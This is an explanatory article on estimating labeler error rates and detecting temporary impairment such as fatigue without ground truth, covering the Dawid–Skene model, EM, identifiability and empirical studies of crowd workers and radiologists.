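# Inferring when a labeler is impaired: label-quality models without ground truth

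## What does it mean for a labeler to be impaired, and what would count as learning it from data?

Data labeling means attaching answers to items, such as which animal a photograph shows, whether an X-ray shows a fracture, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Machine-learning systems learn from these answers, and researchers also use them to test the systems. Labelers, whom many papers call annotators, raters or workers, make mistakes, and some make far more than others. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from the late 1970s, estimates the right answers and each labeler's error rates together, from the labels alone. It treats each labeler's error rates as fixed, but a labeler who is careful in the morning may be exhausted, ill, drunk or bored by the evening. An organiser with no answer key would like to know which labels were given while the labeler was impaired.

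The labels take two forms. A class label puts an item into one of a fixed set of categories. A pairwise preference records which of two options a person likes better. AI companies collect pairwise preferences to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### A labeler who is fit half the time

Suppose a labeler answers yes-or-no questions, and yes is correct for half of them. When she is fit, she gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. When she is impaired, she is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. She is impaired for half of the questions, so her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

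Her accuracy is the probability that her answer matches an item's true label, meaning the correct answer for that item. Her margin is twice her accuracy, minus one, so guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Her margin is 0.8 when she is fit, 0 when she is impaired, and 0.4 on average. A confusion matrix is more detailed, giving the probability of each possible answer for each true label.

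| True label | Fit: answers yes | Fit: answers no | Impaired: answers yes | Impaired: answers no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because her errors are symmetric, a single number determines each of her two matrices. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) calls this special case the "one-coin model". Other labelers may answer no when the truth is yes far more often than the reverse, and each of their matrices then needs two numbers.

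A latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but doesn't appear in it. The true label and the labeler's state at the time are both latent variables. Sometimes an organiser knows the true labels of a few items, called gold items, and mixes them in with the rest to check on the labelers.

Suppose the organiser has no gold items, only a file of labels, labeler names and timestamps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that preference datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably include even rater names, and usually have no direct measure of the rater's state. When this labeler is fit, her share of yes answers is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. When she is impaired, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. If the items arrive in random order, her answers look like a string of coin tosses in both states, so her labels alone contain no information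 about her state. The organiser can learn about it only from other people's answers to the same items, gold items, timestamps, or a prior idea of how impaired people behave.

The last two can be enough when impairment follows a recognisable pattern. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) ordered three annotators' labels by submission and measured the runs of identical answers. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, with a clear trend in two of the three annotators. Runs of five or more also became more common in the same batches where agreement between the annotators fell most steeply. This check depends on tired people repeating themselves. The labeler in the example guesses at random instead, and her average run is two labels long in both states, so the check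 would miss her.

### A bad labeler and a bad evening

A labeler may be right only 70% of the time because she never learned to tell the two classes apart. This is a trait, so her accuracy will be about the same next week. Or she may have good and bad periods that average out to 70%, as in the example. A temporary condition that changes how she produces labels is a state, and a run of consecutive items in one state is a spell. The distinction matters in practice because low skill calls for training or a different labeler, while a bad evening calls for discarding that evening's labels.

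Latent state–trait theory is a standard way to draw this line in psychology. In *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a score consists of a stable trait, a deviation specific to the occasion, and measurement error, and separating them requires repeated measurement. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* applies the theory to 24 cognitive tasks, each given twice, and adds a component for anything specific to a task, such as a trick for remembering the items.

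Research on labeling has mostly focused on labelers' stable traits. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) counts mood, motivation and fatigue among the influences on a labeler, but notes that most papers consider only the labeler's general characteristics, the item and the correct answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists "constant behavior" among the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model.

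Real sessions contain both patterns. In CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers sorted small photographs into ten categories. Each worker labeled 200 images in sequence, interspersed with ten attention checks. Because the correct categories are known, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) could track individual workers' accuracy through a session in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 dropped to about 15% correct around images 100 to 120 and then recovered fully. Both of these changes look like states. Worker 751 and a few others stayed near 10%, which is chance level with ten categories, for most of the session.

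Mou and colleagues interpret the chance-level workers as disengaged. They are surely right, since nearly anyone can tell a frog from a truck, but the inference depends on the task being easy. On a hard task, 200 answers at chance level would look the same whether the worker lacked the ability or just wasn't trying that day, because we can't distinguish a trait from a temporary state that lasts throughout the data.

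A labeler is impaired when their labels follow the truth less closely than usual or, for preference labels, when they follow the labeler's considered preferences less closely than usual. A labeler who feels dreadful but labels as well as ever is not impaired in this sense. The distinction matters because feelings are a poor guide to performance. *Using Signal Detection Theory to Better Understand Cognitive Fatigue* points to a large body of research in which how tired people feel correlates poorly with their accuracy and response times.

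### What a state does to the labels

The simplest effect of impairment is more random error. At noon, a labeler might mistake one in twenty cats for dogs and one in twenty dogs for cats; at midnight, one in five of each. The running example is an extreme case of this. Such errors move the share of correct answers on an item towards one half but not below it, so the majority answer is still right if the group is large enough and the labelers are independent and each somewhat better than chance.

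A state can also push the errors in one direction. A tired passport officer, for example, might start waving everyone through. Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) came close to testing this in *Face matching in a long task*. They had 25 students decide 1,000 times whether two photographs showed the same person, with a five-minute break after every 200 pairs. Accuracy began at just over 80% for both same-person and different-person pairs. The students increasingly answered "same", so by the end their accuracy had risen on same-person pairs but fallen to about 50% on different-person pairs.

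Psychologists describe such results with two numbers: sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two kinds of item apart, and the criterion, which is how readily the person gives one of the answers. In the face-matching task both got worse. Sensitivity fell from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around the fourth, and the criterion moved from −0.23 to −0.46, towards "same". The criterion can apparently also move alone. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, participants had to decide whether to shoot at targets who might be armed. Those short of sleep had a criterion of −0.155 against −0.025 for the rested, meaning that they shot more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity. (The comparison involved about 40 people, so a small loss of sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.)

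A single accuracy figure can hide which kinds of errors a labeler makes. *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention* reports that 23 people detected 91% of targets when rested and 75% after sleep deprivation, while false alarms rose only from 4% to 5%. If half the items were targets, accuracy would have fallen from about 93% to 85%. A labeler with the same 85% accuracy but symmetric errors would miss 15% of targets and raise false alarms on 15% of non-targets, whereas the sleep-deprived participants missed 25% and raised false alarms on 5%. The two sets of labels would give very different counts of fractures or abusive comments.

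Directional error is the more dangerous kind because averaging doesn't remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with invented numbers. If a fifth of comparisons come from raters in a shifted state, and that state raises the probability of choosing one kind of reply by 15 percentage points, the average over all comparisons moves by 3 points, however many are collected. They present the idea as a hypothesis about RLHF data, without direct evidence that raters shifted in this way.

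The state may also change what the person wants. Someone who prefers short, blunt replies when rested may prefer long, kind ones after a bad day, and choosing the kind reply is then not a mistake. In *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015) gave 20 students alcohol and 19 a placebo that smelled of it. The drinkers gave an average of 4.65 out of 20 euros to a medical charity, and the placebo group gave 7.18. The drinkers wanted an extra 13.10 euros to wait eight days for a payment, compared with 9.74 for the placebo group, a difference that is only marginally significant in a direct comparison. Corazzini and colleagues also argue that alcohol did not make choices noisier, because the drinkers' bids for a small gadget were no more spread out than other people's. This is weak evidence, because each person bid only once, so the spread reflects how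 people differ from each other and reveals little about how consistent any one of them is.

The same choices can often be explained either by stable preferences with errors or by changing preferences without errors. In *Is Cognitive Impairment Related to Violations of Rationality*, Davis-Stober, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) had the same people choose between lotteries drunk and sober, and they needed an analysis built for the purpose to distinguish the two explanations.

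A photograph of a frog has a true label whether or not anyone has recorded it, but some things people label may not. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), gives medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic evaluation as areas where an objective answer may not exist. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), which studies emotion labels, calls it "notoriously difficult" to judge a person's reliability without such an answer. A pairwise preference may also have no external right answer, so a labeler's choices are usually compared with what she would choose when rested and given time to think. Models then describe impairment with a rationality coefficient, a number for how reliably she picks the option she values more. Someone has to decide to use the rested labeler as the standard, because if she prefers a blunt reply when rested and a kind one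 when tired, the labels alone don't show that the first is her real preference and the second a symptom of impairment.

### When more data would not help

A parameter is identifiable if the model's assumptions and unlimited data of the kind observed would leave only one possible value for it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the standard definition, which requires that different parameter values always produce different probability distributions for the data.

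To see it fail, give the organiser more than she usually has, and let every item be a gold item, so that she sees whether each answer is right. Compare two labelers:

- Steady: right with probability 0.7 on every item.
- Switching: right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 on every item, because her state changes at random from one item to the next.

Both produce 70% right answers in no particular order. A million gold items would not tell them apart, and neither would a cleverer algorithm.

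Having too little data is a different and milder problem. A labeler who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 85% of the time will average 18 and 17 right answers on 20 gold items, a gap that chance can easily hide. On 2,000 items they will average 1,800 and 1,700, a gap large enough to tell them apart reliably. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that repeated observations can separate similar distributions but never identical ones.

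Identifiability depends on the assumptions as much as on the data. Suppose the switching labeler's states come in long spells. Two neighbouring gold items then nearly always fall in the same state, and she gets both right with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.53. For the steady labeler, the probability is 0.7² = 0.49. Under this assumption, the organiser can tell the two labelers apart given enough pairs.

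Without gold items, label swapping creates another ambiguity. If every labeler is right 90% of the time, the data look exactly as they would if every labeler were wrong 90% of the time and every true label were reversed. Only an outside assumption, such as that most labelers do better than chance, can rule out the second possibility.

Learning that a labeler has a good state and a bad one is easier than learning which state she was in for a given item. If the organiser already knows all the figures in the example, and the state changes at random between items, one wrong answer to a gold item raises the probability that the labeler was impaired at that moment from 50% to 83%, and one right answer lowers it to 36%. Another million items would not make that estimate more certain, because each new item has its own unknown state. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including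 correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) studies unknowns that meet the textbook definition of identifiability but still cannot be determined from the observed data. It examines whether the cluster membership of each data point is such an unknown, and that membership is much like the labeler's state on a single item.

Spells also make impairment easier to infer. If ten consecutive gold items fall within one spell and the labeler gets five of them wrong, the probability that she was impaired rises above 99%. We can't tell from her answers whether she was tired, drunk or bored, since any of those could have produced them.

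## How can error rates be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Doctors make mistakes when they fill in a patient's record, and for many entries nobody ever learns the right answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the right answers.

In their example, five anaesthetists assessed 45 patients' fitness for surgery by reading a standard form for each patient and rating the patient's health from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated them once, so each patient has seven ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed these data and, like Dawid and Skene, did not model any effect of time on the first anaesthetist.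 Both analyses therefore assume that this person was equally reliable on all three occasions. If one occasion fell in a bad week, the extra errors would only raise the anaesthetist's average error rate. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), including Skene, soon studied a larger group of ten anaesthetists and 200 patients in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*.

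### The model

The Dawid–Skene model describes how labels come about. Each item belongs to one of $K$ classes, and a randomly chosen item belongs to class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Each labeler $j$ has one confusion matrix, whose entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that the labeler answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. The model assumes that the labelers' errors are conditionally independent, so once the true label is fixed, one labeler's error gives no information about another's.

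Suppose three labelers, Anna, Ben and Carla, answer yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 70%, whichever answer is correct. On one question, Anna and Ben answer yes and Carla answers no. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014. Each case has probability one half, so the overall probability of the three answers is 0.108 + 0.007 = 0.115. The probability that yes is correct, given these answers, is therefore 0.108 / 0.115, or 94%.

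The likelihood is the probability of the whole set of labels under the model. For each item it adds up the possible true labels, as in the sum above, and it then multiplies the results for all the items:

$$L(\pi,\theta)=\prod_{i}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is labeler $j$'s answer to item $i$. If a labeler skipped an item, the likelihood has no factor for that pair. Dawid and Skene looked for the class probabilities and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

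### One round of the algorithm

There is no simple formula for that maximum. But if the organiser knew the true labels, she could get each labeler's error rates by counting. If she knew the error rates, she could get the probability of each true label by the calculation that gave 94% above. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations, starting with a rough guess at the true labels. The M-step counts each labeler's errors as though the guess were correct, with uncertain items counting fractionally, to get the error rates. The E-step uses those rates to improve the guess. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

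Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have answered 100 questions, and the organiser doesn't know how accurate any of them is. For simplicity, she assumes that errors are symmetric and the classes balanced, so each labeler has a single accuracy and the only relevant information about an item is who disagreed with whom. The counts below are the averages expected from accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The last three columns give the probability that the majority answer is right.

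| Pattern | Items | Starting guess | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Carla disagrees with the other two | 23 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 15 | 67% | 77% | 84% |
| Anna disagrees with the other two | 11 | 67% | 74% | 51% |

Each answer's starting probability is its share of the votes, so an answer with two of the three votes starts at 67%. In the M-step, Anna gets full credit for the 51 unanimous items, two thirds for each of the 38 items where one other person agreed with her, and one third for each of the 11 where nobody agreed. Her total is 80 out of 100. The same calculation gives Ben 79% and Carla 76%.

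In the E-step, each labeler's vote counts according to the odds that the labeler is right, which are 0.80/0.20 = 4.0 for Anna, 3.7 for Ben and 3.2 for Carla. After one round, where Anna and Ben outvote Carla, the odds on the majority answer are 4.0 × 3.7 / 3.2, or about 4.7, which is a probability of 82%. Where Ben and Carla outvote Anna, the probability is only 74%.

By the seventh M-step the estimates are 88%, 81% and 70%, and they then approach 90%, 80% and 70%. At those final values, Anna's vote has odds of 9 and Ben's and Carla's together have odds of 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, so when they both disagree with her, the two answers are almost equally likely. A simple majority vote would side with Ben and Carla every time.

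EM is slow, and whether it reaches good estimates depends on where it starts, although Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, point out that it makes no progress from a completely neutral guess. If every answer starts at 50%, every labeler appears to be right half the time, which leaves every answer at 50%. EM can also settle on a local maximum, a set of estimates that no small change would improve even though a quite different set fits better. *Spectral Methods meet EM* deals with this by computing a good starting point algebraically.

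### Two patients on whom the analyses disagree

The anaesthetists' data show what can go wrong when there are too few labels. Patient 3 got three ratings of 1 and four of 2. Patient 36 got four ratings of 3 and three of 4. Here is the probability that each analysis gives to its preferred category:

| Analysis | Patient 3 | Patient 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | category 2, 100% | category 4, 100% |
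| Pullin and colleagues, single best estimate | category 2, 98% | category 3, 100% |
| Pullin and colleagues, averaging over plausible estimates | category 2, 62% | category 3, 78% |
| Zhao and colleagues | tie between 1 and 2 | category 3, 73% |

Two analyses of the same seven ratings put patient 36 in different categories, each with certainty. With four categories, each confusion matrix has 12 free numbers, so the model has to estimate 60 of them plus three class probabilities from 315 ratings. Category 4 has especially little data. Pullin and colleagues put about 7% of the patients in it, or three people, and Zhao and colleagues note that patient 11 was the only one all the anaesthetists put there.

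With so little data, the best-fitting error rates are often exactly 0 or 1. If an anaesthetist's estimated rate of giving a 4 to category 3 patients is 0, then a single 4 from that person rules out category 3, whatever the other six ratings are. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting from a mild prior belief, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings for each row of each matrix, 60% of them correct. They then average over all the error rates that are plausible given the data. The category is still almost certain for 40 of the 45 patients, so the problem affects only a few.

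Zhao and colleagues get their less extreme percentages by averaging the raters' separate verdicts. Under conditional independence, the evidence should be multiplied instead, so it's hard to know what their percentages mean. They are right to be suspicious of the 100% figures, though. All of these analyses also treat the first anaesthetist's three ratings as independent. If that person misread a form the same way each time, the model counts one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

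### Why agreement reveals accuracy

EM estimates the error rates without making it obvious why the labels contain information about them. For yes-or-no questions with symmetric errors, a few lines of algebra show why.

Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and let $t$ be the true label of an item. Anna's label $x_A$ times $t$ is +1 when she is right and −1 when she is wrong, so the average of this product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is her margin $m_A$. The organiser can't compute it, because she doesn't know $t$. She can, however, multiply Anna's label by Ben's, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Since $t \times t = 1$,

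$$x_A x_B=(x_A t)(x_B t).$$

Anna's and Ben's errors are independent, so the average of the right-hand side is the product of the two averages, $m_A m_B$. We call the average product $c_{AB}$. In the 100 items above, Anna and Ben agree on 51 + 23 = 74 and disagree on 26, so $c_{AB}$ = 0.48. Anna and Carla agree on 66, so $c_{AC}$ = 0.32. Ben and Carla agree on 62, so $c_{BC}$ = 0.24.

That makes three equations with three unknown margins. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels Ben and Carla:

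$$m_A=\sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}}=0.8$$

Anna's accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. The same calculation gives margins of 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Carla, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. EM was slowly approaching these same values. Anna's estimate is higher than Ben's because she agrees with Carla more often than he does. If nobody copies and nobody's errors are linked, two people can agree beyond chance only because both tend to be right, so Anna must be right more often than Ben.

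### One or two labelers are usually too few

As the opening example showed, a single labeler's answers can look like coin tosses no matter how accurate she is. Asking her the same questions again helps only if her errors are independent each time, because if she repeats the same mistakes, her consistency looks like accuracy.

With two labelers, the organiser has one number, $c_{AB}$ = 0.48, and two unknown margins. Anna and Ben could be right 90% and 80% of the time, 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. All three pairs give the same rate of agreement, so having Anna and Ben answer more questions won't show which pair is correct.

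If a labeler's error rate can differ between yes items and no items, each labeler has two unknown error rates, and the share of yes items is also unknown. Two labelers produce four combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations add up to one, so only three can vary freely, which is too few to determine the five unknowns. Three labelers produce eight combinations, which give seven free frequencies for seven unknowns.

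Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, need only two tests. They apply both to people from two populations, one of which has a higher rate of disease. Each population supplies three free numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns, which are the two disease rates and the four error rates. An organiser could do the same with two labelers and two batches of items, provided that one batch has a higher share of yes items and the labelers are equally reliable on both, which would not be true if one of them was tired for the second batch.

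Counting unknowns can mislead, however. In *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) mention a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no answers whose 14 unknowns are not identifiable, even though there are 15 free numbers to estimate them from.

### The general condition

Allman and colleagues get a reliable condition from a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. It uses a property of each labeler's confusion matrix, written with one row for each true label. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number $I$ such that, in every set of $I$ rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. If three labelers have Kruskal ranks $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_3$, all $K$ classes actually occur, and the errors are conditionally independent, then the labels determine everything except the names of the classes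 whenever

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2K+2.$$

For yes-or-no questions, the three ranks must sum to at least 6. A labeler whose answers depend on the truth at all has two different rows and a rank of 2, so three such labelers are just enough. If one of the three guesses instead, that labeler has two identical rows and a rank of 1, and the sum is only 5. The square-root formula fails in this case too. If Carla guesses, $c_{AC}$ and $c_{BC}$ are both zero, and the formula for Anna's margin becomes zero divided by zero. A labeler who was impaired on every item, in the way the opening example describes, would therefore be no use as the third labeler.

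With four categories, as in the anaesthetists' data, the sum must be at least 10, and three labelers with full-rank matrices give a sum of 12. To apply the theorem to more than three labelers, Allman and colleagues divide them into three teams and treat each team's combined answers as one answer.

Allman and colleagues call such a model generically identifiable, because an accuracy picked at random has zero probability of being one for which the model fails. But an accuracy can easily be close to one of those cases. Suppose Carla is right 55% of the time, a margin of 0.1. Then $c_{AC}$ is 0.08 and $c_{BC}$ is 0.06. On 400 items, each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so their ratio and the estimate of Anna's margin could come out as almost anything. The model is still identifiable, but the organiser would need thousands of items to benefit from that.

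Large labeling projects also spread the items over many people, so a given three labelers may have few items in common. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, use only the counts for pairs, which record how often two labelers give each combination of answers to the items they share. Estimating these to a given precision takes fewer shared items than estimating the counts for triples. But when errors are asymmetric, pair counts alone generally don't determine the share of yes items, so the method needs a further assumption. In its simplest form, it assumes that for each class, some labeler hardly ever gives that answer to an item from another class. A radiologist who writes "fracture" only when she is certain would satisfy this for fractures, even if she misses many. The organizer doesn't have to know who these labelers are, as long as they share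 enough items with everyone else.

### Which class is which

A square root can be positive or negative, so margins of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 also satisfy the formula. This is the label swap described earlier. With four classes, there are 24 ways to assign the names.

For yes-or-no questions with symmetric errors, it's enough to assume that one person does better than chance. If Anna's margin is positive, the signs of $c_{AB}$ and $c_{AC}$ give the signs of the other two margins. With EM, the starting guess determines which solution it reaches. Starting from the share of the votes amounts to assuming that majorities are usually right, while starting from the reverse would lead to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the analysis by Pullin and colleagues, the 60% in the prior serves the same purpose. The assumption would fail on a task that most people get wrong, and the failure couldn't be detected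 from the labels.

The hidden classes may also differ from what the labelers were asked to judge. Pullin and colleagues fit the model to the judgments of five dentists who used only X-rays to decide whether teeth were decayed. The model estimated that one dentist found just 41% of the decayed teeth but hardly ever called a healthy tooth decayed, while another found 91% and called 31% of the healthy teeth decayed. But if a cavity doesn't show on an X-ray, all five dentists will call the tooth healthy. Their shared error violates conditional independence, and the model will classify the tooth as healthy and count their answers as correct. The model's "decayed" class is therefore closer to "looks decayed on an X-ray" than to actual decay.

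### Harder items, but the same labeler

In the Dawid–Skene model, a labeler is equally likely to misjudge any item of a given class. Some later models let accuracy vary between items of the same class. GLAD (Whitehill and colleagues, 2009) gives each labeler an ability $\alpha$ and each item an easiness $\beta$, and the probability of a right answer is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$. A labeler with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on items with an easiness of 1, 63% of the time when the easiness is 0.25, and about half the time when it is close to 0. Yan and colleagues (2010) let accuracy depend on the item's measured features, so a radiologist can be reliable on wrists but poor on ribs. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene that estimates each labeler's error rates partly from the other labelers' data, which helps with labelers who have labeled few items.

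None of these models allows a labeler to change over time. GLAD can attribute a wrong answer to the item's difficulty if other labelers struggled with it too. But if only one labeler got it wrong, the model has to treat the error as chance, because it represents her ability as a single number for the whole dataset.

Suppose Carla is the labeler from the opening example, who is 90% accurate when fit and guesses when impaired. As long as her state is unrelated to the items and to the others' errors, every figure above stays the same, because her accuracy on a random item is still 70%. The model estimates that accuracy correctly but gives her vote the same weight in both states. This matters most for the 11 items on which Ben and Carla disagree with Anna, where the model gives a 51% probability that Ben and Carla are right. The probability is really 80% for the items Carla answered while fit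 and 31% for those she answered while impaired, so the organiser should side with Anna on the latter.

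## How much does one person's labeling accuracy change?

Carla's accuracy differs by 40 percentage points between her two states. Most real labelers seem to vary by only a few points. A small number become much less accurate partway through a session, and the largest studies would mostly miss these drops.

### Months of steady work

The best evidence for stability comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations that workers produced over periods of three to nine months. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and others checked those question-answer pairs. A description or pair counted as correct if most of its checkers accepted it, and a checker's vote counted as correct if it matched the majority. The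 researchers also judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2% of them.

They then followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which takes five to seven hours.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
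| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The last column ignores the direction of each change, so one worker's improvement can't cancel another's decline. It limits how many of these workers could have been like Carla. If her spells lasted for days, her first and last tasks would fall in different states about half the time, and her accuracy would change by 20 points on average. If workers like her accounted for the whole 3-point average, they would be about 15% of the workers. The real share must be lower, because chance alone produces some change.

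Workers' early accuracy also predicted their later accuracy well. For question writers who had done at least 200 tasks, Hata and colleagues used each person's accuracy on the first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last 10% of tasks. The average error was 3.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an error of about 3 points, because five tasks contain only about 70 question-answer pairs.

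Short lapses are harder to rule out, because a worker who loses concentration for ten minutes in every hour will be about as accurate in her last week as in her first. Measuring accuracy also won't detect some kinds of slacking. About 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions drifted towards sentences that were correct but generic enough to fit almost any image.

The table also leaves out people who quit early. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images and 177 of the 3,913 checkers reached 100 tasks. Anyone whose work got worse and who quit before then is missing.

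Another experiment by Hata and colleagues suggests that such people do leave. They had 1,134 workers check image descriptions and required them to get either 96% or 70% of recent attention checks right. Accuracy averaged 93% to 95% in every group, so people didn't slack off when the standard was low. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their own rating, 200 stopped working once it fell below 96%.

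Many of the 200 workers had probably not become less accurate. The rating covered the last 30 checks, and two mistakes were enough to fail. A worker who is always 94% accurate makes at least two mistakes in 30 checks more than half the time. Still, under such a rule, a worker who has a bad spell is likely to disappear from the data soon after the bad spell begins.

### Collapses within a session

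The CIFAR-10H photo-labeling data preserve the order of each worker's 200 answers, so Mou and colleagues could measure changes within a single session by comparing each worker's first 100 answers with their second 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and 18 of the 2,571 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than 10 percentage points between the halves. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops.

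Luck could explain a few of these drops. A worker with a constant accuracy of 95% would show a drop that large about once in 3,000 sessions, so we should expect roughly one among 2,571 people. At a constant 85%, it would happen about once in 50 sessions, so there could be several more among the less accurate workers. But luck doesn't explain a collapse like that of worker 454, described earlier. Worker 54, who passed the attention checks, improved over the first images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered.

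Comparing halves misses many lapses. Someone who guessed on ten photographs in a row would lose about 8.5 points of accuracy in that half, too little to be counted. A longer lapse in the first half would look like an improvement. The 0.7% is therefore an estimate of how many workers had a large decline late in the session, and the share who were impaired at some point could be considerably higher.

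These results are compatible with those of Hata and colleagues. If each of the 18 workers lost 20 points, the average for all 2,571 would fall by only 0.14 points. A bad half hour also lowers someone's average over several months much less than it lowers their accuracy on 200 images.

### Tired radiologists or different scans

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms as evidence that expert labelers' accuracy declines. The radiologists' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly called normal, was about 83% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 72% between 10 a.m. and noon.

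*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) analysed 197 reading assessments, one per radiologist, so different people apparently read at nine and at eleven. The researchers adjusted for experience and specialist training, but the groups could have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show that any radiologist got worse.

The readings took place in workshops at annual conferences, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020). Each radiologist read 60 cases, 40 of them normal, so the gap amounts to four or five extra false alarms per person. Specificity was back at 81% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon, then fell to 74% between 4 and 6. That doesn't look like tiredness building up over a day, and the researchers ruled out fatigue because nobody was working a normal eight-hour day. Alshabibi and colleagues found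 that time of day had no significant effect on cancer detection or on a combined measure of performance. If it had any effect, it may have made the radiologists more inclined to suspect cancer.

Studies that follow the same people find smaller changes. In AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, 32 radiology fellows read 10,090 body scans. They made errors that affected patients' care in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings, and 69% of the fellows had a higher error rate at night. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of major discrepancies in their preliminary reports doubled from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours, which matters a great deal to patients but lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

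Even these comparisons could partly reflect differences between patients, since someone who needs a scan at three in the morning may be harder to diagnose. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* shows that the mix of cases changes with the hour. Subtle abnormalities were most common between 3 and 4 p.m., at 44%. Errors across the study's 1,006 radiographs did not differ significantly between morning, evening and night shifts.

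*The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,004 prostate scans read by 26 radiologists. Their cancer-suspicion scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose slightly during the day, by 0.005 per hour, or 0.05 over ten hours. The radiologists may have become more suspicious, or the patients with late appointments may have been more likely to have cancer.

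Position within a batch is probably a fairer test than time of day, because neighbouring cases are less likely to differ systematically. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) followed seven readers through more than 170,000 cases. The readers called women back for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) covered 2.9 million mammogram readings and found that both correct and false alarms became rarer later in a batch. In both studies, readers seem to have become less willing to suspect cancer as they went on, which is a change in their criterion and not simply more random error.

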